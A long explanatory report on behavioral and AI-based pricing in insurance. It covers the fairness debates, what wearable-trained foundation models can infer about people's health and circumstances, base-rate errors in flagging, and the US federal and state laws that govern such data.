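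Cevolini and Esposito also worry that this kind of steering conflicts with the purpose of insurance. People can start a business or buy a house more confidently if they know that insurance will cover a disaster. François Ewald, a historian of insurance, called insurance a "liberator of action" for this reason. Cevolini and Esposito fear that behavioral pricing could make it an "inhibitor of action", and note that Progressive's Snapshot program advised customers to "drive less overall".

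Insurers mainly want to reduce their own claims, so "paternalism" may not be quite the right word. But this motive gives customers another reason to be wary. If a mother drives to a nightclub to bring her son home, the insurer bears much of the cost of a crash but gains nothing if he gets home safely.

### Choice, prices and prevention

Insurers can reply that nobody has to join, which is a good answer as long as people who refuse do not pay much more and those who join understand what they are agreeing to. It is a weaker answer for people who cannot meet the targets. In the Finnish groups, one participant thought the policies were "a little bit unfair" to people with chronic illnesses who have trouble moving. Another participant had called the rewards fair because buying the policy was voluntary, but came to share this concern.

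Tanninen and colleagues also found that participants often described friends and relatives as controlled by their devices but thought they kept a healthy balance themselves. People commonly overrate their self-control in this way, so some may agree to an insurer's prompts because they expect to ignore them.

Insurers can also point out that prices have always influenced behavior. A deductible encourages people to avoid losses, and a no-claims discount rewards them for avoiding claims. Cevolini and Esposito think it important that a no-claims discount depends on whether a claim occurred, while a driving score depends on how the customer drove. The older method leaves people free to avoid accidents in their own way. A driver who has gone 20 years without a claim could reasonably resent being scored as unsafe.

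A clean record is weaker evidence of safe driving than it seems. Someone with a 5% chance of a claim each year has about a 60% chance of going ten years without one, and someone with twice that risk still has about a 35% chance. A no-claims discount therefore rewards many risky drivers and penalizes some careful ones who were unlucky. If a driving score predicts claims better, it can be fairer to both groups, even though it interferes more with how they drive.

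The reply about prices is strongest when the insurer charges what the behavior adds to expected claims. If a late trip adds $1 and the insurer charges $1, the mother can decide whether collecting her son is worth the money. She can't decide this if the insurer uses a vague score, because she can't tell what the trip will cost her. If the insurer charges $10, it discourages a trip that may be worth the added risk.

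The third defense is that prevention benefits everyone in the pool. It does when claims fall and the insurer passes on the savings. The insurer also does not always need to hold the data for prevention to work. Peppet describes an American program that sent parents alerts about their teenagers' speeding and seat belt use. The insurer gave a discount because the parents were watching, but received none of the data. Few adults would want a relative to monitor them, but an app could give them private feedback without reporting to the insurer.

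Rules against behavioral pricing can seem paternalistic too. Peppet thinks neither giving people control over their information nor forbidding insurers to ask for it would stop unraveling, because people with good records would still volunteer them. He considers a ban on using the information more likely to work, but calls such bans "inherently paternalistic" because they stop people from making deals both sides want.

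However, a ban can aim to protect the other four drivers, who pay more because of the $400 driver's choice but had no say in it. That makes it more like a rule against pollution than a seat belt requirement, which protects people from their own choices. The case for a ban then depends on whether the harm to the other drivers outweighs the $400 driver's saving and any gain in safety. Peppet expects strong opposition from people who would benefit from sharing their records, and thinks they are likely to include many who are wealthy and well educated.

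### Should people pay for their choices?

Supporters of actuarial fairness would charge each of the five drivers their own cost, while supporters of solidarity would let them share the total. Cevolini and Esposito argue that behavioral data intensifies this conflict between fairness to the individual and fairness to the group. They cite work by the sociologists Meyers and Van Hoyweghen on how insurers put ideas of fairness into practice. A young man who drives carefully can already object to paying the average for young men, and a monitoring device lets him prove that he drives carefully.

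*Does Proactivity Affect Insurance Solidarity and Individual Responsibility?* (Cevolini and Esposito, 2025) describes three forms of solidarity that the sociologists Lehtonen and Liukko identified. In the weakest, people pay according to their risk and share only the losses due to chance. In the second, everyone pays the same whatever their risk, so low-risk people subsidize the rest. The strongest also takes income into account. Germany's statutory health insurance works this way, according to *The ethics of behaviour based insurance models* (2025), because members contribute according to their means and receive care according to their medical needs. Actuarial fairness is compatible only with the weakest form.

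Luck egalitarianism, a position in between, holds that people should bear the costs of their choices but not of their bad luck. Suppose the $1,200 driver costs $400 more than average, $100 because they speed for fun and $300 because they commute to a night shift that they cannot change. An actuarially fair price is $1,200, and full solidarity would make it $800. A luck egalitarian would charge about $900 and spread the other $300 across the other drivers.

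On this view, behavioral pricing has a real advantage over pricing by age or sex because people have control over how they drive. *That's Not Fair* (Chalkias, 2025) describes solidarity as easing the burden of misfortune that strikes people "through no fault of their own", which leaves room to charge reckless people more. But to apply this principle, an insurer has to know which behavior people choose, and a sensor does not record why someone drove late at night.

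Even knowing why someone takes a risk may not show how freely they chose it. Cevolini and Esposito cite the example of a worker with little education who takes a dangerous job because it is the only one that pays decently. The worker chose the risk, but the alternative was poverty. A driver who speeds between two badly paid jobs is in a similar position. Exercise and diet depend partly on money, free time and where people live, so a step count reflects both choice and circumstance.

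An insurer could try to correct for this by comparing people in similar circumstances, for example by rewarding night-shift workers who brake more gently than other night-shift workers. But it would then need to know people's working hours, health and perhaps income, so they would have to give up more privacy to get a price that was fairer to them in this sense.

Luck egalitarianism can also seem too harsh, because taken strictly it gives a reckless driver no claim to help after a crash. Insurance usually does help such drivers, and Cevolini and Esposito consider this one of its main achievements. In the 19th century, employers and moralists often blamed workers for their own misfortunes, and an injured worker might depend on the employer's kindness. Insurance made it possible to compensate people without first deciding who was at fault.

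They fear that behavioral programs will bring blame back, because customers who exercise every day may no longer want to share costs with those who don't. This is plausible, but they offer little direct evidence that it has happened. In the Finnish focus groups, the customer who had defended activity rewards grew less sure after hearing about people with chronic illnesses. This was only one conversation, but it suggests that discussing these programs can strengthen solidarity as well as weaken it.

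### Has insurance really become individual?

McFall (2019), in *Personalizing solidarity?*, doubts that insurance could reach the future some critics imagine, in which each person pays only for their own risk and the common pool disappears. She argues that insurers can only calculate risk for groups, so even a price that looks personal depends on how people with similar characteristics have fared. Her main case is American health insurance, where the law also restricts individual pricing.

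In car insurance, simple arithmetic also supports her. A driver with a 5% chance of a claim each year makes one claim every 20 years on average. An insurer would need around 100 claims, or 2,000 years of driving, to estimate that driver's risk to within about 10% from their own claims alone. Insurers use telematics to avoid this wait, comparing the driver's braking and speed with those of thousands of other people. This puts the driver in a smaller group, but the driver still shares the cost of crashes with everyone in it.

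Insurers have also changed their pricing less than one might expect from the excitement about new technology. Cevolini and Esposito drew on 20 interviews with people in and around the industry, along with other research, and concluded that insurers still mostly calculated premiums in the traditional way and used behavioral scores separately to award bonuses. One software provider told them that insurers preferred to be "all carrot and no stick". In American car insurance, however, several large companies raise premiums for poor driving scores.

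The main complaints about behavioral pricing remain even though insurers still pool risk. The baker who drives before dawn pays more whether the insurer puts them in a group of one or a group of 10,000. McFall herself argues elsewhere that behavioral data has broader effects than people realize, because it changes how insurers classify, manage and sell risk as well as how they price it.

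## How does AI change what insurers can infer?

AI models can now estimate a person's health, age and employment from smartwatch readings. The newest models first learn general patterns from the readings of millions of people, without using any medical information, so they need relatively few medical records to start predicting a new condition. But their predictions are often wrong about individuals and may add little to the medical evidence life insurers already have. In surveys by US regulators, a few life insurers and more health insurers said they were exploring AI for wearable data, but none reported a working system that used this data to set prices.

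### Learning without a diagnosis

A conventional model learns to predict diabetes from people who have had a diagnosis or a blood test, and the results serve as labels. Labels are expensive to collect, while a watch produces thousands of readings a day at almost no cost. A foundation model, a large model that developers train on general data and then adapt to many tasks, can learn from the unlabeled readings first.

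*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SensorFM, a Google model of this kind trained on up to ten weeks of readings from each of five million Fitbit or Pixel Watch wearers. Each day of data is a grid, with a row for each of 34 measurements (such as heart rate, steps and skin temperature) and a column for each minute. During training, the software hides parts of the grid, the model predicts the missing values, and the software adjusts the model to reduce its errors. To predict a missing hour of heart rate accurately, the model has to capture how heart rate depends on movement, sleep, time of day and the wearer's fitness.

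After this training, the model can condense a person's readings into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers then take a much smaller group of people whose condition they know and fit a simple formula:

score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*z*₁ + *b*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*₅₀*z*₅₀,

where each *z* is a number derived from the embedding and each *b* is a weight estimated from the labeled group. The large model has already done most of the work, so the formula needs few labels. To predict smoking, for example, Google had answers from only 1,500 people, about 120 of whom smoked.

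Apple researchers Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) used a different training method in *Beyond Sensor Data*. They trained their model on 15 million weeks of records from about 162,000 people to give similar embeddings to weeks from the same person and different embeddings to weeks from different people. A model trained this way learns whatever makes one person's weeks recognizable, which could include walking style, resting heart rate and daily routine. *Learning Longitudinal Health Representations from EHR and Wearable Data* (2026) reports that both training methods are widely used for wearable data.

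Device makers have the largest datasets, but other companies can copy their methods. *Inertia-1* (2026) gives open instructions for building such models from motion data alone, and its tests include disease prediction. An insurer with a popular fitness app could try to build one from its customers' records, if the law and the app's terms allowed it.

### What a watch can reveal

Researchers often measure these predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

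The Apple team tested its model on 57 tasks. One of its strongest health results was for pregnancy, with an AUROC of 0.921 when the researchers combined it with a model that reads the watch's pulse sensor. A simpler method using averages of the same behavioral measurements plus age, sex and BMI reached 0.804. Pregnancy changes the body and behavior, including exercise, step counts and the way a person walks. Respiratory infections (0.763) and injuries (0.688) were harder to detect.

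The combined model also detected beta-blocker use better than the pulse model alone, probably because these drugs lower heart rate throughout the day. An insurer could therefore use watch data to guess at a prescription that an applicant had not mentioned.

Google tested SensorFM on 13,985 people from three other studies. The table compares SensorFM's AUROC for some of the 35 tasks with that of a model that used only basic demographic information.

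| Prediction | Demographics alone | SensorFM alone |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed cardiovascular condition | 0.701 | 0.712 |
| Diagnosed high blood pressure | 0.762 | 0.786 |
| Prediabetes, from a blood test | 0.731 | 0.704 |
| High score on a depression questionnaire | 0.653 | 0.726 |
| Takes medication for depression or anxiety | 0.594 | 0.819 |
| Smokes | 0.629 | 0.870 |
| Has Medicaid | 0.589 | 0.814 |
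| Currently works | 0.637 | 0.912 |

SensorFM, trained on five million people's data, predicted heart disease only slightly better than demographics did, although this estimate is rough because only about 35 people in the test had a diagnosis. Demographics predicted prediabetes better than SensorFM did. The model was much more informative about mental health and daily life. It could often distinguish people who had a job from those who did not, perhaps because work affects when people sleep and move. It could also often identify people on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes, although few people would expect a step counter to reveal that they are poor.

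Both companies' results come from volunteers who already owned the devices. About 79% of the people in Google's tests were white and only 4% were Black. Many of the diagnoses in both studies were self-reported. SensorFM may not work on other brands of watch without further adaptation. The Apple team says its model is not designed to forecast a person's future health, which is what a life insurer most wants to know.

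### Forecasts from one night's sleep

In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) trained a model, SleepFM, on 585,000 hours of overnight recordings from about 65,000 people. They then used it to predict, from a single night's recording per person, which of 5,019 other patients would later develop each of 1,041 conditions.

For 130 of these conditions, SleepFM ranked people's risk correctly in at least 75% of the pairs it compared. The figure was 85% for dementia, 80% for heart failure and 84% for death from any cause. A model that used only age, sex, BMI and race reached 79% for death, so most of SleepFM's ability to predict death could have come from facts an insurer can learn from an application form. SleepFM's improvement over this simpler model was larger for neurological conditions.

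These recordings came from clinical equipment that measures brain waves, muscle activity, heart rhythm and breathing, far more than an ordinary watch records. Most of the people were patients whose doctors had referred them for a sleep study, so the model may be less accurate for healthy insurance applicants.

### Cars, phones and shopping

Driving and shopping records can also reveal health information, sometimes without any AI. A car parked at a dialysis center three times a week suggests that someone in the household is being treated for kidney failure. Prenatal vitamins in a grocery order suggest a pregnancy, though the shopper may be buying them for someone else.

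Gradual changes are harder to interpret. A driver who gives up night trips may have failing eyesight, or may have retired. Slower typing could come from cognitive decline or a cracked screen. A model could look for such patterns across millions of people, but the watch studies don't show how accurate it would be with driving or typing records. One of Google's three studies logged how often people unlocked their phones and which kinds of apps they used, but SensorFM's predictions used only the wearable data.

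### What language models add

Much of what underwriters read is free text. A doctor's letter might mention that a patient has slept badly since a divorce and has stopped taking a drug. An older model can use these details only after someone has entered them as separate fields. A language model can extract them itself and combine them with a prescription history and a summary of watch data. Poor sleep, fewer steps and a missed refill mean little separately, but together they might suggest depression.

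Insurers already use AI for parts of this work. Some American health insurers said in a survey that AI helped them extract information from scanned clinical documents when deciding whether to approve treatment in advance (Humphreys, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, 2025). In Europe, nearly two-thirds of the 347 insurers surveyed by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, were using generative AI, though most were still testing it on a small scale (*Generative AI Market Survey*, 2026).

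Narayanswamy and colleagues had a language model write three health summaries for each of 31 real people. The first used only demographics and daily watch data, the second added SensorFM's predictions, and the third added actual medical results instead of the predictions. Four doctors, who did not know which was which, preferred the summaries with SensorFM's predictions to those with only demographics and watch data, and rated them about as highly as those with medical results.

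The doctors rated qualities such as relevance and safety but did not check each prediction, so their ratings don't show that the predictions were as accurate as medical tests. The researchers had also told the language model to describe the predictions in words instead of numbers. That may suit health advice, since a worried reader can see a doctor. But in an underwriting file, it could turn a 30% chance of diabetes into "signs of diabetes", and the underwriter might not realize how uncertain the prediction was.

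Language models also reduce the work of building new predictors. The Google team had AI agents write and test more than 30,000 programs that turned SensorFM's embeddings into predictions. The best programs outperformed the simple formula on 16 of 20 yes-or-no questions. An insurer that once needed a team of specialists to predict one condition could eventually use such agents to try predicting dozens.

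### Why most people flagged may be healthy

Suppose 5% of 10,000 insurance customers have a condition, and an AI test flags 80% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The test flags 400 of the 500 people with the condition, but it also flags 10% of the 9,500 people without it, which is 950 people. Of the 1,350 people flagged, only 400, or about 30%, have the condition.

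A larger share of flags is wrong when the condition is rarer. If only 1% of customers had the condition, the same test would flag 80 people with it and 990 without it, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

This hypothetical test is also better than most of the watch-based predictions. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, it has an AUROC of about 0.93, similar to Apple's result for pregnancy. SensorFM's AUROC for depression was 0.726. A test with that AUROC and the same 90% specificity would catch about a third of people with the condition. At 5% prevalence, about 85% of the people it flagged would not have it.

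An insurer can still set prices that are right on average. Suppose people with the condition cost $5,000 a year and everyone else costs $1,000.

| | Customers | With the condition | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 400 | $2,185 |
| Not flagged | 8,650 | 100 | $1,046 |

If the insurer charges each group its average cost, its premiums cover its claims exactly. Everyone in the flagged group then pays $2,185, which is $1,185 too much for the 950 healthy people and $2,815 too little for the 400 with the condition. An audit that compared premiums with claims for each group would not detect these errors.

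All insurance prices involve some averaging of this kind, and an insurer could fairly say that $2,185 is its best estimate for anyone flagged. But a medical test could often settle whether a person has the condition. At $100 each, testing everyone flagged would cost $135,000, compared with $1 million for all 10,000 customers. Life insurers that offer policies without a medical exam already do something similar when they require an exam for applicants with unclear results. With testing, a healthy person who was wrongly flagged would face some inconvenience and worry instead of paying an extra $1,185 a year. If the insurer instead refused everyone flagged, it would turn away 950 healthy people to avoid 400 with the condition.

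### Removing a trait may not remove its influence

If a regulator forbids an insurer to use age or sex in a model, deleting them from the data may achieve little if the model can infer them from the remaining data. The Apple model identified sex from behavioral data with an AUROC of 0.999 and estimated age to within 3.7 years on average. Adding the pulse data reduced the average age error to about 2.5 years.

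Erturk and colleagues point out that this may be partly circular, because some of the watch's measurements are calculated using the wearer's age and sex. That probably doesn't explain all of it, since the model based on pulse readings also identified sex almost perfectly.

Google found something similar when it added demographic information to SensorFM's predictions. It helped the smaller models considerably but barely helped the largest one, which suggests that the embeddings already contained much of that information. Adding demographics did not improve predictions of who had Medicaid.

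None of this proves that an insurer's price would depend on a forbidden trait, because the final formula might give little weight to the parts of the embedding that reflect the trait. But the insurer would have to test for this, and the usual corrections for proxy discrimination require data on the trait. Some companies infer the missing data, so the kind of inference that could let an insurer discriminate can also help it check whether it does. In the health insurance survey, 32 of 84 companies said they used statistical methods to infer protected characteristics. Those that inferred race to test their models for bias most often used a person's name and address, and one mentioned speech technology.

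### Reasons a customer can use

A driver who gets a poor score for braking hard 12 times can understand why. A customer can't get a similar explanation for a score based on an embedding, because the embedding's numbers have no labels and each may combine traces of sleep, movement and heart rate over several weeks. Software can show which numbers raised a person's score, but a customer who learns that the 17th number was high still doesn't know what to change or dispute.

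Thapa and colleagues acknowledge this problem with SleepFM. They showed that brain signals were most useful for predicting neurological and mental disorders, and breathing signals for respiratory ones, but they say more work is needed to explain individual predictions. An insurer could truthfully tell an applicant that the model relied on their breathing during sleep, and the applicant would still not know what was wrong with their breathing.

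A customer could challenge the conclusion instead of the reasons. For example, someone flagged for diabetes can take a blood test. But they have to know about the flag first, and a forecast of dementia in 20 years is much harder to disprove.

### Old models and old data

Predictions can also become less accurate as the world changes, a problem known as drift. A new watch may count steps differently, a new drug may make a disease less deadly, and a discount may attract a different sort of customer. SleepFM's accuracy fell somewhat on patients recorded from 2020 onward, whose data the researchers had kept out of training. Drift is especially a problem for life insurers, because a premium they fix today may have to last for decades.

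In the health insurance survey, 63 companies said they tested their models for drift and 25 said they did not. Some described tracking changes in both the incoming data and the model's results. For a life insurer, even good monitoring may detect errors too late, since it could take many years of deaths to show that a prediction was wrong.

Stored data, by contrast, can become more revealing with time. Some of SleepFM's recordings date from 1999. A patient who slept at a clinic that year had little reason to expect that software would one day use the recording to estimate their risk of dementia. Some car insurers keep driving data for 25 years or indefinitely, so they could likewise apply future models to old trips.

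Deleting the original readings may not solve this. Narayanswamy and colleagues found that SensorFM's embeddings could be compressed to 150–200 numbers without losing much information. A company that deleted a customer's minute-by-minute heart rate but kept those numbers could still use them to predict conditions it had not considered when it collected the data.

### How much would an insurer gain?

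The gains may well be small. The Apple model beat the simpler method on 39 of 47 medical conditions and medications, but the median improvement in AUROC for those was only 0.017. *OpenMHC* (2026), which tested several models on wearable data from 11,894 people, also found that carefully tuned older methods such as XGBoost were highly competitive with foundation models.

Life insurers also start with much better information than the methods in these comparisons used. They can ask applicants about their diagnoses, check their prescriptions and order blood tests. Many of the conditions the models detected were ones people had reported in a questionnaire, so an honest applicant would tell the insurer about them. None of the three main studies tested how much its model would add to a full underwriting file, and it is also unclear how much Klarity's mortality scores would add.

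The gains could be larger where insurers know less. An applicant may hide a smoking habit or not know about an illness, and mental health is harder to check with a blood test than physical health. A health insurer barred from pricing by health could still use predictions to decide whom to advertise to. Even a slight improvement in accuracy could be valuable to an insurer competing for the healthiest customers.

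The models are still improving. SensorFM's average AUROC across yes-or-no questions rose from 0.664 for the smallest version, trained on 5,000 people, to 0.752 for the largest, trained on five million. The researchers saw no sign that the improvement was leveling off. But for now, there is much stronger evidence that these models can detect facts about people than that they would help a life insurer predict deaths.

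### What insurers say they do

Insurers' own reports describe much less ambitious uses. According to NAIC, only three of the 94 companies in the 2023 survey of life insurers were using, planning or exploring AI for wearable devices, and all three were still at the research stage. Two of the 94 had working systems to detect disease and one had a system to detect smoking, but the published results do not show what data these systems used.

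The life insurers also used different technology, mostly regression and combinations of simpler models. None of the models they listed for assigning risk classes was a neural network, the type of model behind SensorFM and SleepFM. That may have changed since 2023.

Health insurers showed more interest two years later. Of the 93 companies surveyed, 22 were using, planning or exploring AI for wearable devices in their individual plans, and 21 for disease detection. Companies were also looking into AI to calculate the factors that determine premiums, and three mentioned a category that included biometrics and wearables, but Humphreys reports that no company had put such a system into use.

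In the same series of surveys, 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers were using, planning or exploring AI, compared with 92% of health insurers. The figures are not directly comparable, because the car and home surveys left out some common statistical models that the other two counted. The figures also include uses ranging from fraud detection to advertising, so they don't measure how many insurers apply AI to behavioral data.

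Car insurers have gone furthest in using behavioral data to set prices, but their programs score how people drive, which is a much narrower task than inferring from smartwatch data whether someone is pregnant, depressed or out of work.

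## What does US law allow and forbid?

The legal limits on how American insurers use behavioral data depend mainly on the type of insurance. Federal law prevents insurers from basing most health insurance premiums on step counts or sleep data. Life insurers can use this data fairly freely, and car insurers can base prices on how people drive in every state except California. Several states have begun to regulate insurers' algorithms, but most of the new rules require insurers to supervise their models without defining which results are unacceptable.

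| Type of insurance | Can behavior affect the price? | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Tobacco use only, apart from workplace rewards | Affordable Care Act |
| Life and disability | Yes | State bans on unfair discrimination |
| Long-term care | Yes | The same bans, plus state review of premium increases |
| Car | Yes, but no driving scores in California | State rate regulation |
| Home | Yes | State rate regulation and the Fair Housing Act |

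### Health insurance and the wellness exception

For people who buy their own health insurance or get it from a small employer, the Affordable Care Act lets premiums vary only by age, location, tobacco use, and whether the policy covers one person or a family. The oldest adults may pay up to three times as much as the youngest, and tobacco users up to 50% more than non-users. These insurers also cannot refuse an applicant because of poor health.

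The rules for large employers are looser. An insurer can base the total price on the health of the whole workforce, so a company with healthy employees may pay less. The insurer still can't charge one employee more than a colleague in the same position because of health.

Workplace wellness programs are the exception. The 30% limit on rewards applies to programs that require an activity, such as walking a certain distance, or a result, such as lower blood pressure. The limit rises to 50% if the program also aims to reduce tobacco use. These rules set no limit on rewards that people get just for joining a gym.

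The rules also protect people who cannot meet a target. If a heart condition makes a step goal unsafe for an employee, the plan must waive the goal or offer another way to earn the full reward. If a target is based on results, the plan must offer an alternative to anyone who misses it, whether or not they have a medical reason. John Hancock's life insurance customers have no such federal right, though the company can make exceptions.

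Disability law adds some uncertainty about how large wellness rewards can be. Employers may ask workers medical questions for a wellness program only if taking part is voluntary, and a reward of thousands of dollars can make it feel compulsory. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, once treated programs with rewards of up to 30% as voluntary. The advocacy group AARP sued, a federal court found that the agency had not justified the figure, and the limit lapsed in 2019. The EEOC proposed a replacement in January 2021 but withdrew it within weeks.

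### Where HIPAA stops

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, protects health information only when certain parties hold it, mainly health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle data for them.

HIPAA can therefore protect one copy of a heart-rate record but not another. It usually doesn't cover the copy on a watch maker's server because the customer bought the watch directly. If the customer sends the record to a doctor, HIPAA protects the doctor's copy. It also protects a copy that a health plan collects through its own rewards program, but usually not one that an employer collects through a program outside the plan.

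Medical records can also lose HIPAA protection when they go to a company the law doesn't cover. If a patient authorizes a doctor to send records to a life insurer, for example, HIPAA doesn't control what the insurer does with them. HIPAA doesn't cover disability or car insurers either, but it does cover most long-term care insurers.

Even where HIPAA applies, it mostly controls who can see information rather than what insurance costs. It generally lets a covered insurer use medical information in underwriting if other laws allow that.

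### Life, disability and long-term care

No federal law stops a life insurer from asking for a year of step counts or charging more to people who walk less. The same is true of disability insurance, which replaces income when someone cannot work, and long-term care insurance, which pays for help with daily living.

State laws forbid unfair discrimination in life insurance, usually by requiring equal treatment of people in the same class who have the same life expectancy. An insurer that can show inactive people die sooner may put them in a different class. Most states do not approve life insurance premiums in advance, so a regulator might not examine a new factor unless someone complained. The Americans with Disabilities Act makes an exception for insurers that classify risks in line with state law.

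The rules on genetic information differ by type of insurance. A 2008 federal law bars health insurers from using it, but does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. Florida extended the ban to all three in 2020. Even Florida's law would probably not cover a heart disease risk that a model inferred from watch data, because the model would not have used genetic information.

John Hancock's promise not to reclassify customers using Vitality data therefore goes further than the law requires.

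### What "unfair discrimination" means

States regulate car and home insurance more closely. A 1945 federal law, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, leaves most insurance regulation to them. Insurers generally have to file their rates with the state, and in some states they must wait for approval before using them. The usual standard is that rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory.

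The ban on "unfairly discriminatory" rates is narrower than most people would expect. It mainly forbids price differences that do not match differences in expected costs. Suppose drivers who brake gently cost an insurer $600 a year and those who brake hard cost $750. Charging the second group 25% more is fair in this sense, but charging them 60% more is not.

If most of the hard brakers belong to one ethnic group because that group tends to live on crowded streets, the 25% difference is still lawful under the traditional insurance standard. Some civil-rights laws are stricter. An employer, for example, may have to justify a test that screens out far more people from one group, even if it never meant to discriminate. Many states ban the direct use of race in insurance, but a permitted factor can still have unequal effects.

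The Fair Housing Act, a federal civil-rights law, can apply to home insurance. Courts have allowed some claims against home insurers over practices with unequal effects, while insurers have argued that the act should not interfere with pricing based on risk. No similar federal law covers car insurance.

### The model bulletin on AI

In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which each state can issue as its own. It tells insurers to have a written program covering governance, notice to consumers, risk management and outside vendors, as Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025) explains. Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia had adopted it by May 2026, according to the NAIC's list (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance, and the list shows nothing for the other 22 states.

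The bulletin mostly restates existing law. Connecticut's version, the state Insurance Department's *Bulletin MC-25*, relies partly on the state's ban on unfair insurance practices. An insurer with an excellent written program could still use a driving score that raises premiums for night workers, provided the score predicts claims.

Enforcement has also been slow. Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025) found no sign of significant enforcement in the states that had adopted the bulletin. To check compliance, 12 states began testing a standard set of questions about insurers' AI in March 2026, including questions about its purpose and data sources. The document, called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, is neither a law nor a rating system, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). Regulators planned to consider a final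 version at their fall meeting. NAIC is also expanding the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*.

Connecticut may go further. In December 2026 it proposed that insurers continually test the AI used in underwriting and claims and have a way to stop unauthorized actions by AI systems, according to Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*.

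### Colorado's missing test

Colorado has the most ambitious law. Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, forbids insurers to use external consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other traits. External consumer data is information that an insurer gets from outside the application and its own claims files.

The law defines unfair discrimination more broadly than the traditional standard does. An insurer discriminates unfairly if it uses data that is correlated with a protected trait and this leads to a disproportionately bad outcome for people with that trait, beyond what the data's link to losses and costs reasonably justifies. An insurer can therefore break the law without intending to discriminate, but it can defend some unequal results by showing that they reflect differences in claims.

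The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) sets requirements for insurers. Its list of external data includes telematics, locations and purchasing habits for car insurers, and biometric data and data from connected devices for life insurers. The regulation applies to every insurance practice, and the statute counts marketing as one, so it could cover a health insurer that used shopping data to advertise only to people who seemed healthy.

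The company's board or a board committee must oversee how the company uses the data. The company must also keep an inventory of its models and check whether they become less accurate over time. It remains responsible for models it buys from vendors. When external data contributes to an unfavorable decision, the company must give the customer enough information to take "meaningful action". For a driver, this might mean learning which trips lowered the score, though the regulation does not specify this.

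The regulation's central requirement is that insurers test for racial discrimination, but the state's insurance division has not adopted any tests for them to use. A 2023 draft rule, which was never adopted, would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, then investigate gaps of at least five percentage points in approvals or 5% in premiums. In October 2024, the division told life insurers that they did not yet have to describe their testing in annual reports. It reissued the guidance in June 2026 for life, car and health insurers, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

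| Type of insurance | Governance rules apply? | First full compliance report | Testing standard adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Yes | December 2024 | No |
| Car | Yes | July 2026 | No |
| Health | Yes | July 2026 | No |
| Home | No | None | No |

The choice of test could decide whether a price is lawful. In the earlier night-driving example, charging night drivers $220 more would pass a test that compared premiums with average claims, because as a group they did cost that much more. But the $120 not caused by night driving itself would fail a test for proxy discrimination. Five years after Colorado passed its law, insurers still do not know which kind of test they will have to pass.

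### New York's search for alternatives

New York relies on guidance instead of a new statute. In a draft circular letter on external data and AI, the state said it expected insurers to test models for fairness. Bailey (2024), in *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers*, called the draft a likely sign of what other regulators would do. The state issued the final letter, Circular Letter No. 7, in July 2024.

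The letter covers underwriting and pricing and describes a three-step assessment. The insurer first checks whether its data or model disproportionately harms a protected group. If so, the insurer needs a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the difference. Even with such a reason, it must look for a less discriminatory method that would meet its business needs.

The third step could matter a lot for driving scores. For example, a model that counts all hard stops might predict claims well but raise prices for people in crowded neighborhoods, while a model that adjusts for traffic might predict almost as well with a smaller price gap. The traditional standard would allow the first model, but New York expects the insurer to look for the second and change its method if the alternative meets its needs.

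The letter also warns insurers that they cannot refuse to explain a decision because a vendor's algorithm is secret. It suggests several statistical measures but sets no limit that every insurer must meet. This gives insurers some flexibility, but also lets them choose a measure that makes their models look fair.

### Could the federal government override these rules?

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge in court state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. He also asked for a proposal for federal legislation to override such laws. In the order, he criticized the ban on "algorithmic discrimination" in Colorado's general AI law, and a similar objection could apply to the state's separate insurance law.

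An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress could override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Levy (2026) reported in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that six months after Trump's order, Congress had stalled and states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act gives state insurance rules extra protection from federal law. A federal law does not displace a state law that regulates the business of insurance unless the federal law specifically relates to insurance. If Congress banned state AI rules without mentioning insurance, Colorado's insurance regulation might therefore stay in place. Congress could still remove this protection by saying clearly that the ban covered insurers.

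### California's dispute over driving scores

California's Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, requires car insurers to base prices mainly on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience, in that order. The state's elected insurance commissioner may approve other factors. State regulations define the safety record by traffic violations and at-fault crashes. An insurer may use a device to verify mileage, but not to score braking or speed.

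California's Assembly Bill 311 would have let drivers choose telematics instead of the official record. The July 2026 text, the California Legislature's *Consumer Driving Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026), would have given drivers stronger protections than they have in most states. Insurers would have needed written consent and could not have required monitoring or penalized anyone who refused it. They could have offered a discount for taking part only with the commissioner's approval. The bill would have barred them from selling the data and limited how they could use it in marketing, underwriting and claims. If a driver asked to correct a trip recorded by phone, the insurer would have had to accept the correction, except in cases of repeated fraud.

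Supporters argued that a driving score measures safety better than a record that depends on where police patrol. The bill cited a 2022 study of several cities which found that, after adjusting for how much people sped, police made more speeding stops in neighborhoods with more non-white residents. Speeding measured by telematics was unrelated to a neighborhood's racial makeup. These findings are a good argument for measuring speed directly, but they don't show that scores based on hard braking or night driving would be equally neutral.

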